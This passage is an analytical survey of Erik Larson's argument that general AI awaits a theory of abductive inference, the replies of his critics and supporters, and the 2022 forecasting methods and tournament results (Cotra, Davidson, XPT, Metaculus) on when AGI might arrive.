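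## 2021: Erik Larson's case that general AI is not near, and the replies

Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* came out in April 2021, less than a year after OpenAI described GPT-3. Larson, an American computer scientist who specialises in programs that process language, did not think models like GPT-3 were bringing AGI closer. He argued that researchers had built machines for two kinds of inference, and that general intelligence depends on a third.

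### Two kinds of machine and three kinds of inference

Larson divides the history of AI by type of inference. Early hand-written programs performed deduction, applying given rules to given facts, while machine learning performs induction, finding regularities in examples. In a September 2021 interview for TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, he said that abduction can't come from either one or a mixture of the two, because the three are "formally distinct", each with its own pattern of premises and conclusion.

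Larson also has a practical complaint about each of the two older approaches. In FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, an interview from 2022 or later, he says that even a good rule of thumb applies only in some situations, so a program needs further rules for when each one is relevant. These rules soon become unmanageable on an ordinary street. Machine learning doesn't require people to write the rules, but it learns from earlier examples, so Larson says it can't handle novelty.

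One of Larson's examples of novelty is Copernicus, as the philosopher William Hasselberger recounts in *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a mostly favourable review in The New Atlantis. In the sixteenth century, a lot of data supported the view that the Sun and planets circle the Earth, and astronomers had built elaborate models to account for the data that didn't fit. Copernicus's alternative had little extra predictive power at first. Larson concludes that no rule entailed it and no pattern in the observations pointed to it, so Copernicus must have reached it by some other kind of thinking.

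Earlier researchers had written programs that they called abductive, and Larson dismisses these too. He told TechTalks that abductive logic programs were reformulations of logic programming, "which is a variant of deduction", and that Bayesian networks "are variants of induction". In the book he calls the networks "abduction in name only". He has a good point, since both kinds of program are limited to hypotheses that a programmer has supplied.

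But the labels are wrong, or at least applied too hastily. A logic program can assume rain and then drop the assumption when given the information that the roofs are dry, which deduction doesn't allow. These programs do part of abduction with deductive and inductive tools, which is awkward for someone who holds that the tools can't be combined.

Larson thinks combining techniques is useful. IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, mixed several techniques, and in 2021 he was trying to improve search and question answering by joining models like GPT-3 to databases of facts. But he doesn't expect such hybrids to reach general understanding. He writes that "we are stuck in traps" without what he calls a fundamental theory of abduction.

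### Reading as detective work

Larson's evidence that abduction matters every day comes mostly from language. In the book's fourteenth chapter, which the Independent Institute's reviewer thinks may be its best, he works through the three kinds of inference as they apply to a mundane story about a man buying groceries. The method is easy to reproduce with another story of the same type:

*Tom took a carton of milk to the till and patted his pockets. Then he put the milk back on the shelf and walked home.*

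A reader who knows that the shop requires payment and that Tom couldn't pay can deduce that he didn't buy the milk. The reader can also know by induction that people usually keep their money in their pockets. But the story never mentions money, so the reader has to guess that Tom put the milk back because he didn't have his wallet. The reader makes this guess without considering that the milk might have been sour or that Tom might have remembered a carton at home. If the next sentence were "His wife had texted him a photo of the fridge", the reader would immediately drop the guess and assume Tom had been patting his pockets to find his phone.

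On this account, people use abduction to follow a plot, notice irony, resolve a pronoun and keep up a conversation. Hasselberger illustrates this with a sentence from the philosopher John Haugeland, "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Readers take "it" to mean the raincoat, because a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a raincoat there.

Larson thought machines were very bad at this. Hasselberger quotes him as calling the state of the art in machine reading comprehension "pitiful", and the Australian magazine Inside Story reports his finding that Google Translate still had trouble with Bar-Hillel's sentence about a box in a pen. In November 2021 he built a talk around a pronoun puzzle. A speaker praises computers to an audience but warns that "they" will regret having bought a current model, and the reader has to see that "they" means the audience. By then fine-tuned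 models had been answering about 90% of the standard puzzles of this kind correctly for two years. Those scores had flaws, so Larson could reasonably distrust them, but the puzzle was still poor evidence of what machines couldn't do.

### What he claims about time

Larson disputes the belief that AGI is inevitable and that researchers are already on the way to it. Hasselberger quotes his reply to the second claim, "We have not", and reports that Larson considers the eventual arrival of AGI a "scientific unknown" that would first require fundamental breakthroughs. Larson is more hopeful in the FARSIGHT interview than in his subtitle. "I don't mean to say that it's impossible", he says, since nature has produced general intelligence and people should eventually be able to do the same.

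The Independent Institute's reviewer complained that Larson shows abduction is difficult to program but never that it can't be done. Larson would presumably agree, but the reviewer adds that, after hearing him speak at a technology conference, he thought Larson was more convinced that the whole enterprise was futile. Mind Matters (2021), an online magazine connected with the Discovery Institute, an American think tank where Larson is a fellow, likewise summed up his November talk as showing that computers will never achieve artificial intelligence. A reviewer of the book for the same magazine also went further than Larson, in *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*.

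Larson comes closest to giving a date when he describes his reaction to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers would be as smart as people by 2029. When Larson first read this, he thought it possible, since 2029 was about thirty years away. By 2005 he thought it couldn't happen within twenty years without a major scientific breakthrough that nobody could foresee. Those twenty years ended in 2025 without a system that researchers generally accepted as AGI, so his doubt about that period was justified. But he has not said how long a breakthrough should take, and he can't if nobody could foresee it.

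Larson does make one claim that affects how long the wait might be. In a passage quoted in The Critic's *The limits of logic*, he writes that nobody "has the slightest clue" how to program abduction, "and, surprise, no one is working on it". If that were true, a long wait would be more likely, since people seldom find what they aren't looking for. But it was an exaggeration even then, because Bhagavatula and colleagues had published ART, a collection of thousands of everyday stories to explain, the year before. Neglect is also ambiguous evidence. Larson needs his readers to believe that abduction is both neglected and very hard, but a problem that nobody has tried may turn out to be easy. If many able people had worked on it for fifty years, it would probably be hard.

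Larson's stronger complaint about research culture is that the belief that AGI is inevitable draws money towards ever larger data projects and away from people with new ideas. His example is the European Union's Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme costing over a billion dollars that set out to simulate an entire brain. He may be right that this was a poor investment, but such spending would delay AGI only if the neglected people would have found the missing idea.

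### Whether two kinds of inference can make a third

The step from "formally distinct" to "can't be combined" is a mistake. Logic has a simple counterexample. The operation NOT turns true into false and false into true, and the operation AND gives "true" only when both its inputs are true. Neither can do the work of OR alone. Together they can:

A or B = not (not A and not B)

NOT and AND together can produce every operation on truth values. Two things can therefore be enough to build a third even when all three are different, so Larson needs a reason that applies specifically to inference.

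Bayes' theorem is a fairly direct attempt to build abduction. People estimate from past cases how often streets get wet and why, which is induction. They then put the estimates into a formula, which is deduction. The result is a ranking of explanations. Larson would have to answer that the woman at the window supplied the list of causes herself, and that real abduction includes thinking of them. In a sentence that several reviewers quote, he writes that people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities".

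A simple program can produce hypotheses, though. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it could print every possible string of ten words, and the output would include any explanation that fits into ten of those words. But there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, such strings, so a useful program must put the promising ones near the front, and so must a person. The remaining difficulty is the order in which ideas come up, which is roughly what worried Fodor. The forms of the three inferences don't show whether a machine could learn a good order from experience.

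Larson's argument is also in tension with what he concedes about nature. No single brain cell performs abduction, and as far as anyone knows, none performs deduction or induction either. If a person can reason abductively with parts that don't, then we can't find out what a whole machine can do by listing the kinds of operation its parts carry out.

### What a system can learn from prediction

Larson's argument against machine learning is separate from the irreducibility claim and rather stronger. He told TechTalks that because learning systems are driven by data, "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak", and that people often draw conclusions that are not in any data. He uses "induction" to mean extending a pattern from past cases to similar new ones. A language model learns by predicting text that people have already written, so it seems that it can only extend old patterns.

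However, "induction" describes how a model learns, and the model may learn to do something other than induction. GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, yet it could do most three-digit additions, few of which it had seen before. Addition is a clear case of deduction, so inductive training had produced some ability to deduce. The fact that the training is inductive doesn't settle whether this sort of training can also produce an ability to explain.

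Training a model to predict text even rewards abduction in some cases. In another of Larson's examples, Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", the detective Dupin considers a double murder, valuables left in plain sight and a voice that witnesses took for a foreign language, and infers that the killer was an orangutan. A model might reach the last page of a similar story that it hasn't seen before and have to predict the word after "the killer was". If it only knows which words are common in crime fiction, it will favour "butler". A model that can work out what would explain the clues will predict better, and training favours whatever improves prediction. The goal of prediction therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning abduction, though the ability may be too rare or too intricate to emerge from training.

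Floridi and his co-authors (2025) defend a view close to Larson's. They hold that language models only appear to reason abductively, because the underlying process that produces their words involves chance. That description of the process is accurate, but a list of plausible diagnoses is equally useful to a doctor whether or not chance played a part in producing it, and nobody thinks that people's hunches follow strict rules.

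Novelty is the harder part. Larson is right that a conclusion about something unprecedented can't be copied from a record of precedents, but people also have only the past to work with, through their memory, education and evolved brains. Copernicus had read that some ancient Greeks believed the Earth moved, and he said so in the preface to his book. His mathematics and his willingness to take the idea seriously were an enormous achievement, but he was also reworking old material. To establish a barrier, Larson would have to say what people add to their past experience that training can't supply, and he says nobody knows.

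The remaining argument is that nobody can program abduction. Larson has since supplied the best evidence against relying on it. In *From Data to Thoughts* (Mind Matters, 2024), he observes that language models produce perfectly structured grammar although nobody gave them explicit grammar rules. Linguists had tried for decades to write out the complete rules of English without finishing. Since training produced grammar that programmers couldn't write, their inability to program abduction gives little reason to think that training won't produce it.

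### Two reviewers who disagree about the word

The Independent Institute's reviewer objects that "abduction" covers too much in the book, where it becomes "inference that sits at the center of all intelligence". Larson's examples support this objection. He follows Peirce in counting even the recognition of an azalea as an abductive guess from raw sensation, and he also counts Copernicus's proposal that the Earth goes round the Sun. If recognizing an azalea is abduction, then image-recognition programs already do some of it, and the claim that nobody knows how to build it is false. If only something like Copernicus's insight counts, then most people never do any, and a machine could do nearly all the work people do without it. Larson's argument needs a meaning between these two that stays the same in every premise.

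Researchers who run experiments on abductive inference have had to settle on a definition. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) define it as working out the hidden hypothesis that explains some observed behaviour. This definition is narrow enough that a machine could fail a test of it.

Hasselberger has the opposite objection, that abduction is too narrow. He agrees with Larson that the hype about AI rests on a thin idea of intelligence, and he explains what common sense involves better than most critics do. He lists things he knows about the coffee mug on his desk, such as that it will hold a handful of batteries and that it played no part in the French Revolution. Almost none of these had ever occurred to him before. When wind from the window scatters his papers, the only thing that matters about the mug is that it will hold them down, and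 he sees this without first ruling out the other facts as irrelevant.

But Hasselberger says that abduction is still problem-solving, and much of human life isn't. Two people in a lift, for example, might start talking to pass the time, discover a shared interest and end up in a conversation neither expected. No goal fixed at the start would describe what they were doing. A reader of *Othello* has to ask whether Othello really loves Desdemona or is only infatuated, and can keep exploring that question more deeply for a lifetime. Hasselberger thinks people understand love, guilt and betrayal partly from the inside, because these things matter to them, and he quotes Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn".

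Hasselberger's account of what machines may lack is serious, and would remain so even if AI systems reached top scores on every test of abduction. It is less useful for forecasting, because indifference delays AGI only where it makes a system's work worse. Indifference might do so in teaching or negotiation, for instance, but Hasselberger would need evidence of a difference that students or clients could detect.

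Hasselberger's review also weakens Larson's case, perhaps unintentionally. He points out that the tasks Larson calls abductive, such as solving a mystery or finding the right sense of an ambiguous sentence, have well-defined objectives that could conceivably be used to train an algorithm. If so, machine learning is well suited to acquiring abduction. He thinks the lasting obstacles are elsewhere.

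### A claim of impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe, a German entrepreneur who works on AI, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the claim that Larson avoids. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. In outline:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, made up of the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. No one can model a system of this kind in mathematics accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour on a computer.
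3. Building AGI would require such a model.
4. So no one can build AGI.

The second step takes up much of the book. A complex system, as they define it, exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts affect one another in ways that shift with the context, and it keeps changing, so its past is not a representative sample of its future. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead with a few equations, but no one has equations for what a person will say next. They argue that learning from data doesn't help, because it works only when new cases resemble old ones, and conversations constantly depart from earlier ones.

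The third step is doubtful, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if most of this is true. The weather is also a complex system. No model can tell whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular afternoon next spring, but a good one can generate a month of Norwegian weather that a meteorologist would find realistic. Similarly, an intelligent machine has to say something about as sensible as a person would, and many different replies would do, so it doesn't have to predict what a particular person would have said.

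Defenders of the argument can answer that copying the nervous system is the only known route to general intelligence, since people are the only example of it. But this is a claim about present knowledge, like Larson's, and it gives up the claim of impossibility. The most testable part of Landgrebe and Smith's book has also held up poorly. They argued that machines would be unable to converse as people do, and within months of publication millions of people were talking to ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that these conversations fall short of human ones in depth and over long periods, but a proof of impossibility should not have to rely on a difference of degree.

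### A supporter who changed his mind

William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher, praised Larson's book in 2021 for what then seemed an almost "ironclad" case. He went further and thought AI would never be capable of inference to the best explanation. In *Inferring the Best Explanation via Artificial Intelligence* (Dembski, 2023), he describes how two days with GPT-4 changed his view.

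On the first day he asked it to choose the better of two explanations, and it did well. Colleagues objected that it had only selected from a supplied list, so on 12 September 2023 he wrote a story with no list of explanations to choose from. In the story, Fred, a concert pianist, is playing at his friend Joe's bar when he suddenly has to stop. The customers look on, puzzled. Joe puts a gun to Fred's temple, and Fred is startled, thanks him and resumes playing.

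GPT-4 suggested that Fred had a rare medical condition that made him freeze until a jolt of fear released him. Dembski noticed that this doesn't explain why the customers were puzzled rather than alarmed. When he then gave GPT-4 the word "hiccups", it immediately explained the whole story as a friend's attempt to scare away the hiccups. Google's chatbot Bard, given the same story and hint, still couldn't say why Joe thought a gun would help, and it did no better a month later.

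The evidence is weaker than Dembski's excitement suggests. He supplied the best hypothesis himself in his hint, so GPT-4 then only had to recognise its merits. His story also resembles a well-known puzzle in which a man asks for a glass of water, the barman points a gun at him and the man says thank you. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included that puzzle, so it is a little surprising that it needed the hint. Still, GPT-4 worked out without help that Joe was frightening Fred to cure him, which was the most peculiar feature of the story, and Larson's argument had given Dembski no reason to expect even that.

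A friend of Dembski's suggested that GPT-4 might be weighing far more hypotheses than any person can hold in mind, much as a chess program looks at millions of positions. Dembski liked this idea because it would make people more impressive for managing with far fewer. That may be so, but a critic who explains how a machine gets its answers in this way is no longer arguing that machines can't get them.

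### Larson on language models since 2023

Larson's own views have changed more gradually. In a 2023 post quoted in Mind Matters' *Mythic AI is Dangerous* (2023), he still called human-level AI an open question and described language models as confined to the web, unable to drive a car or act in the physical world. His essays since then still conclude that present systems are not on the way to general intelligence, but for different reasons. The word "abduction" does not appear in the three longer essays from 2024 and 2025 or in the latest, from 2026.

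What he wrote about in 2024 was truth. He explains in "From Data to Thoughts" that a language model calculates the probability of each next word w given the context C, P(w | C), and has no separate means of checking whether the result is true. So it invents things. Adding a checker turns the calculation into

P(w | C) × Verify(w),

and he objects that this is only a filter placed after the real work, "not a leap toward genuine intelligence". He says the same of training that rewards a model for good answers.

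He is mistaken about training. In the usual method, the reward changes the settings of the model that writes the answers, so it affects what the model proposes in the first place. Filtering is also important. Lipton describes inference to the best explanation as generating candidates and then rejecting the bad ones. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proposing the right hypothesis on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 300 attempts, the chance of proposing it at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a reliable checker will then find it. If the model's chance is zero, no filter will help. Success therefore depends on whether the right hypothesis is ever among the candidates, and on whether anyone can build a reliable checker for the subject, which is much easier in mathematics than in history.

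Also in 2024, Larson wrote in Mind Matters' *Machine Intelligence and Reasoning* that the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles by the French researcher François Chollet, showed that the field was not on a path to AGI. The best score was 34%, which he called worse than flipping a coin. The comparison doesn't work, because the solver has to draw a whole grid of coloured squares, and a random guess would almost never be right. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified scores of about 98%. Those scores don't put the field on a path to AGI either, but Larson can hardly dismiss them after treating 34% as decisive.

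Larson's most interesting recent argument restates the old point about novelty. In *Just When Human Reason is Most Productive — AI Makes Things Up* (Mind Matters, 2025), he says language models are not mere parrots, since they produce new combinations of words, and that Emily Bender "went too far" in calling them that. But he argues that they produce whatever fits the data they were trained on. A physicist proposing relativity in Newton's world is trying to describe reality and is prepared to break with everything accepted. A model working beyond its data will produce something that merely sounds right, so it is least reliable where human thought is most valuable.

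The case that prompted the essay doesn't fit this very well. A chatbot modelled on the psychologist Martin Seligman had made up details about his connection with a charitable foundation. That is an error about an ordinary fact that somebody could have looked up, far from the frontier of physics. People at the frontier are mostly wrong too, as Peirce said of guesses in general, and they make progress because experiments and colleagues correct them. Larson does say that models can't experiment or learn from new evidence. That is a fair description of a model working alone with its training data, but a less accurate one of a system that can run a program, read the result and try again.

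Larson makes his largest concession in *After AI*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter. He writes that AI has made "a quantum jump" in capability, and in his own field. He has joined a lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic for taking the text of his book, and he says that its model then "impressively went about answering the hard natural language questions" that the book had presented as notorious challenges. These answers prove little on their own, because a model trained on the book has its questions in the training data. But Larson doesn't raise this objection, and he treats the jump as real.

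He also finds the cause disappointing. In his view, researchers got there with enormous amounts of text and computing power, plus "a tweak", his term for a design that lets a model consider all the words of a passage at once. Google researchers had published that design in 2017, four years before his book. So when he wrote that language understanding awaited a fundamental theory of abduction, the main idea behind the systems that would answer his questions was already in print and widely used. He knew the field well but did not recognise the design as the missing piece, perhaps because it looked too ordinary. AGI may yet need something deeper, but his experience is a reason not to conclude that it must be far off just because one cannot see how to build it.

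Larson still claims that AI systems lack understanding. The publisher's description of *Augmented Human Intelligence*, his forthcoming book with the investor Chee-We Ng, attributes the models' abilities to "statistical induction at scale", without any grasp of meaning or purpose. In *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*, published in April 2026, Larson wrote that the grounding problem, how a word like "cup" comes to refer to an actual cup, is unsolved and that the field has "mostly routed around it". In "After AI", he regrets that people have learned nothing from the new machines about how their own minds work.

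That regret may be justified even if AGI arrives soon. In the FARSIGHT interview, Larson said that a legitimate test of language understanding would convince him that a machine was intelligent, and predicted that a language model would not grasp the difference between him riding a horse and a horse riding him. He named robots and vehicles that cope with unfamiliar surroundings as the other great frontier. He has since conceded much of his argument about language, without saying which test would now persuade him.

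## 2022: how forecasters weighed the need for a breakthrough

Larson thought that AGI would need a breakthrough nobody could foresee, and he didn't estimate how long it would take. People who had agreed to forecast a date had to estimate how likely it was that AGI needed a missing idea, and how soon someone would find it.

### Putting a missing idea into numbers

An illustration with invented figures shows how the two judgements combine. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within 20 years if it needs no breakthrough. If it does need one, suppose the breakthrough has the same chance r of arriving each year, and that AGI then follows at once. The chance of a breakthrough within 20 years is 1 − (1 − r)²⁰, which is 33% if r is 2% and 64% if r is 5%. If q is the chance that AGI needs a breakthrough, the total is

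P = (1 − q) × 0.8 + q × [1 − (1 − r)²⁰].

| Chance that AGI needs a breakthrough | AGI within 20 years, if r is 2% | AGI within 20 years, if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38% | 66% |
| 50% | 57% | 72% |

A person can therefore be 90% sure that present methods lack something essential and still think AGI more likely than not within 20 years. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is 5%, being 50% sure instead of 90% sure changes the total probability by only six points. The yearly chance makes a bigger difference for someone who is 90% sure. Larson's arguments are nearly all about q, the probability that something essential is missing, and he offers very little about r, the yearly chance of finding it.

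The illustration assumes one breakthrough, but AGI may need two, each with a 5% chance a year. If researchers look for both at once and the searches are independent, the chance of finding both within 20 years is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%. If nobody can start on the second until someone has made the first, the chance falls to 26%. If a single idea would solve both problems, the chance goes back up to 64%. The chance therefore depends on how the unsolved problems are connected as well as on how many there are.

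The yearly chance may not stay fixed either. If it starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each year as more people join the search, it reaches about 12% in the twentieth year, and the chance of a breakthrough over the whole period is 70% instead of 33%. Delays lower the chance of having a working system by the end of the period. If engineers need five years to build one from the idea, only the first 15 years of searching count, and a 5% yearly chance of a breakthrough gives a 54% chance of a working system instead of 64%.

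AGI may also be possible without the missing idea but require a thousand times as much computing power. Its timing would then depend on when someone could afford that much.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, treats computing power as the main limit. It forecasts transformative AI (TAI), which Cotra defined as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Many readers took her dates as dates for AGI, which is a different target.

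She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained one, so she used comparisons from biology. One of these "anchors" is the computation a child's brain does while growing up, and another is all the computation nervous systems did during evolution. The anchors differ enormously, so she spread her probabilities over a wide range. For comparison, GPT-3 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

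Next she estimated when a developer could afford that much. Computation gets cheaper, developers spend more on their largest training runs, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. If each of these improves by a factor of two every two and a half years, which is close to Cotra's figures for the first part of the period, a developer can afford the equivalent of eight times as much computation after two and a half years and 4,096 times as much after ten. The model then gives the probability for each year that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar reports that Cotra's best guesses gave a probability of about 46% by 2050. Cotra's overall median was 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040.

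This model allows for missing ideas in two places. The trend in algorithms includes small ones. For large ones, Cotra reserved 10% of the probability in case all her anchors were much too low, which covers the possibility that the methods of 2020 would never be enough at any realistic price. Someone who agreed with Larson would reserve far more. If that 10% contributes nothing by 2050, the whole 46% comes from the other 90%, so raising the reserve to 90% would cut the result to about 5%.

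The critic would have to add some probability back for the chance that somebody finds a different method in the meantime. Cotra thought her model's probabilities were probably too low for distant dates for this reason, since researchers might well have found an entirely different path by 2075. She expected them to be too high for dates only a few years off, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even when the computation was affordable.

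*Forecasting transformative AI*, an introduction to the model for general readers, called it the best available method for making a best guess, but admitted that it had little history behind it compared with, say, climate modelling. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluded that the model's premises had held up impressively but estimated that its date was about twenty years too late. Larson would have expected the date to be too early. The estimate relies on more recent forecasts, since transformative AI has not arrived.

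### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried a method that doesn't require an opinion about what AI still lacks. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked what someone should expect if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and had not yet succeeded. Open Philanthropy's announcement of the report defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

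As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each calendar year as one trial with a constant chance of success. This is the r of the illustration above, except that nobody knows its value, so the forecaster has to learn it from the failures. The traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of success in the next trial, after n failures and no successes, as 1/(n + 2). But with n = 0 the rule gives 1/2, and nobody in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with a probability of 50%. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, f. In the simplest version of his rule, the chance for the next year after n failures is

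1 ÷ (n + 1/f).

The table applies this to the 64 years from 1957 to 2020. The four values of f are examples.

| Chance in the first year (f) | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance between 2021 and 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 1.5% |

How much 64 years without AGI should lower a forecast depends on the forecaster's starting estimate. Someone who thought AGI was easy and gave it a 50% chance each year has to lower that to 1.5%. Someone who started at 0.33% already expected decades of failure and only has to lower the chance to 0.27%. The promises of AGI that AI researchers have made since the 1950s therefore count mostly against the people who made them.

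Calendar years are also a crude measure of research effort, so Davidson considered counting researcher-years or computation instead. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, the next seven or so years will contain about as much research as all previous years combined, so past failures count for less. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. For 2100, his *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. He also examined how the estimates change if AGI requires several separate achievements or might be impossible.

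The weak point is f, the probability of success on the first trial, which Davidson based on other ambitious goals in science and technology. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. The objection is fair, because no one can observe the first year of AI research many times. Still, anyone who infers from past failure that AGI is distant implicitly assumes such a number, and Davidson's method at least shows how much the inference depends on it.

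### The 2022 tournament

Cotra and Davidson each worked from one person's assumptions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which was mainly about catastrophes such as pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI. Some were superforecasters, people who had answered short-range questions unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on AI, on other particular risks, or on existential risk in general.

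Participants worked through four stages, first making their own forecasts and then discussing them in teams, which wrote up their main arguments. The organisers could not pay people for being right on questions that would take decades to settle, so they paid them partly for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for persuasive arguments. The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other and agree, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds.

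One question was when the first "advanced AI" would appear. This meant a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in no more than 100 hours of play. Another was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. A survey after the tournament used a stricter definition of AGI, requiring cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour or have transformed the world just as profoundly. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* is the source of the answers in the table.

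| Question | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070, stricter definition | 13% | 20% |

Only nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI, and only five the one about Bostrom, so their medians could have been very different if a few other experts had volunteered. The experts were also not a random sample. According to a comment on the Institute's announcement, about half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. According to another comment, which quotes the full report, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI.

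The superforecasters' answers were not very consistent. They gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060 but AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Part of the gap is reasonable, since a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a warehouse or a law firm. But about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while about 38% agreed with the nearly equivalent statement that AGI would arise within the next 50 years. The wording of the questions evidently affected the answers a good deal.

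If the superforecasters were certain that AGI needed a breakthrough, their 13% chance of AGI over the 48 years to 2070 implies a chance of about 0.3% a year, much like the chance that Davidson's rule gives for f = 1 in 300. Suppose instead that they saw even a 10% chance that no breakthrough was needed, and an 80% chance of AGI by 2070 in that case. That would account for 8 of the 13 percentage points, and the remaining 5 would imply only about a 0.1% chance of a breakthrough each year. Few people who think an idea is missing would expect to wait close to a thousand years for it. More likely, many of the superforecasters doubted that AI would become a cheap replacement for all human labour for reasons that had little to do with missing ideas, such as cost, robots and regulation.

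A second comparison suggests that computing power was not their only concern. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' predictions about chip prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance that the computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. Asked directly about transformative AI by that year, the superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the survey defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year. But a nearly tenfold gap is too big for most of the superforecasters to have accepted Cotra's view that computation was the main obstacle.

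### Metaculus's test for weakly general AI

Many participants compared their dates with those on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part. Its best-known question about AI asks when a "weakly general" system will first be announced. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs;
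- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande;
- do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, after seeing only a few past papers;
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image, exploring all 24 rooms, in less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so that it could, for example, explain its answer to a Winograd schema or describe what it is doing in the game. This requirement rules out four separate programs tied together.

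Two of the four conditions concern language, so the question partly turns the old argument about understanding into a forecast. Some conditions were much closer than others. By 2022 specially trained models had already passed 90% on WinoGrande, but a general system that could also play *Montezuma's Revenge* was further off. One tournament team pointed out that any such list may include a task no company cares about, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. The date could then slip by years because nobody had tried, and the delay would not be evidence of a deep obstacle.

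On 31 October 2022, when the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for this question was 2028. The median for a harder question, with a longer conversation test and a physical assembly task, was 2040. Hadshar judged the tournament's "advanced AI" to be between the two in difficulty, yet the superforecasters put it at 2060. Even allowing for the different tests, they were far more cautious than the Metaculus crowd.

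### The reasons the teams gave

Hadshar also published extracts from the arguments the teams wrote to justify their forecasts. Several teams expecting later dates thought that larger models and more data would not be enough. One wrote, "The current AI research is a dead end for AGI". Another thought that general AI would take "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts", and added that predicting scientific breakthroughs is extremely difficult. Some members of a third team thought AI needed a better understanding of how people think.

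The other common worry was generalisation. A system might master each of the required tasks separately and still be unable to combine them, or to handle tasks for which no one had collected data, and most human behaviour isn't recorded anywhere. One team compared AI with driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. Another argued that earlier approaches to AI had also improved rapidly until they reached their limits, and that nobody can tell where progress will level off while it is still rapid.

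The published summary doesn't mention abduction or name any specific ability that machines must lack. The closest it comes is generalisation, which overlaps with Larson's complaint that machine learning can't handle novelty. Some participants may have read him and others may have had similar ideas of their own, but they evidently didn't need a theory of inference to conclude that something was missing. Because the obstacle is unnamed, their view is harder to refute than Larson's, but it is also less informative, since it doesn't indicate how people would know when they had overcome the obstacle.

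Teams expecting earlier dates pointed to recent progress in language models and to Gato, a 2022 system from Google DeepMind that played video games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm with a single network. They cited the "scaling hypothesis", that scaling up existing methods will produce AGI without further theoretical breakthroughs. One team noted that AI researchers had a long record of choosing tasks that seemed impossible and completing them within a decade or two. Another argued more carefully that adding computation and data probably would not overcome some obstacles, but that there was still a fair amount of probability that it could overcome them all, and that AGI might not require solving all of them. This is the only passage in the extracts that comes close to the calculation with q and r, and the team gave no figures.

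Both sides cited other people's forecasts. Those expecting AGI early mentioned that Cotra's date had moved closer and that the Metaculus median for weakly general AI had moved six years earlier during 2022. Those expecting it late answered that AI forecasts had been too optimistic for decades, and often named Ray Kurzweil. One team quoted a summary by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that put the probability by about 2060 at roughly 50% under biological anchors and 13% under semi-informative priors. Forecasters who think computation is the obstacle can see it shrink from year to year, while those who judge only by past failures have no such sign of progress and lower their estimate a little with each year that passes without AGI.

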